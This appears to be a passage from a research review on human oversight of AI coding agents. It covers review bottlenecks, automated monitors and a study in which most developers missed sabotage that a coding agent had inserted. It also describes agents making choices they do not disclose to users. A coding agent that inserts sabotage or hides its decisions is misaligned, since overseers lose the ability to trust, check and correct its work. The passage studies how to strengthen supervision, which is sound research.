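There is good evidence that people cannot read everything agents write and that they miss many faults. The claim that supervising agents erodes skill has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into older automation and other uses of AI, including a study of essay writing. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents were no worse than others at fixing hidden faults. Their study was small and did not follow anyone over time, so it can't rule out a gradual loss of skill. But their participants improved between rounds,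 which suggests that supervision with feedback can also teach people something.

Others think that software has to do part of the supervising because human attention is limited. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a shift in oversight from giving commands to allocating attention. A rough calculation shows how far review could fall behind. Developers with ParallelPilot completed 0.445 tickets a minute, or about 27 an hour. If each ticket took as long to check as the 10.8 minutes that participants in the other study spent on tasks where they fixed a hidden fault, checking an hour's output would take nearly five hours. This is only an illustration, because the tasks were different and the 10.8 minutes included more than checking, but even a much quicker reviewer would fall behind.

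Software can select what the person looks at. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of programs that monitor agents over long tasks. The monitor has to find important choices that the agent did not point out to the user, such as an assumption it made because the instructions were incomplete. It also has to locate the evidence, so that the user can judge the finding herself without doing most of the reading.

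Warnings from a monitor help only if people act on them. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Explicit warnings from a monitor seem to have made a large difference, but 56% still accepted the malicious code when warned, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

Automated monitoring is also subject to the automation conundrum, because supervisors with a reliable monitor may stop noticing what it misses. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an operator's presence does not prove that oversight is working. When agents delegate to one another, the operator has more to supervise and less time to intervene. The researchers reviewed 240 testing practices but could not assess supervision, because the collection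 did not include the experiments on people that this requires.

The case for partly automated supervision is stronger, because people already cannot review everything at the speeds that Long and colleagues measured. The remaining difficulty is that supervisors may not catch the faults a monitor misses. Researchers could test this by planting faults in an agent's work, having the monitor miss some of them, and comparing supervisors who use the monitor with others who have the same amount of time but no monitor. Supervisors with the monitor would probably catch more faults overall. If they caught fewer of the faults it missed than the other group did, designers would also need to give them some unfiltered work to inspect.
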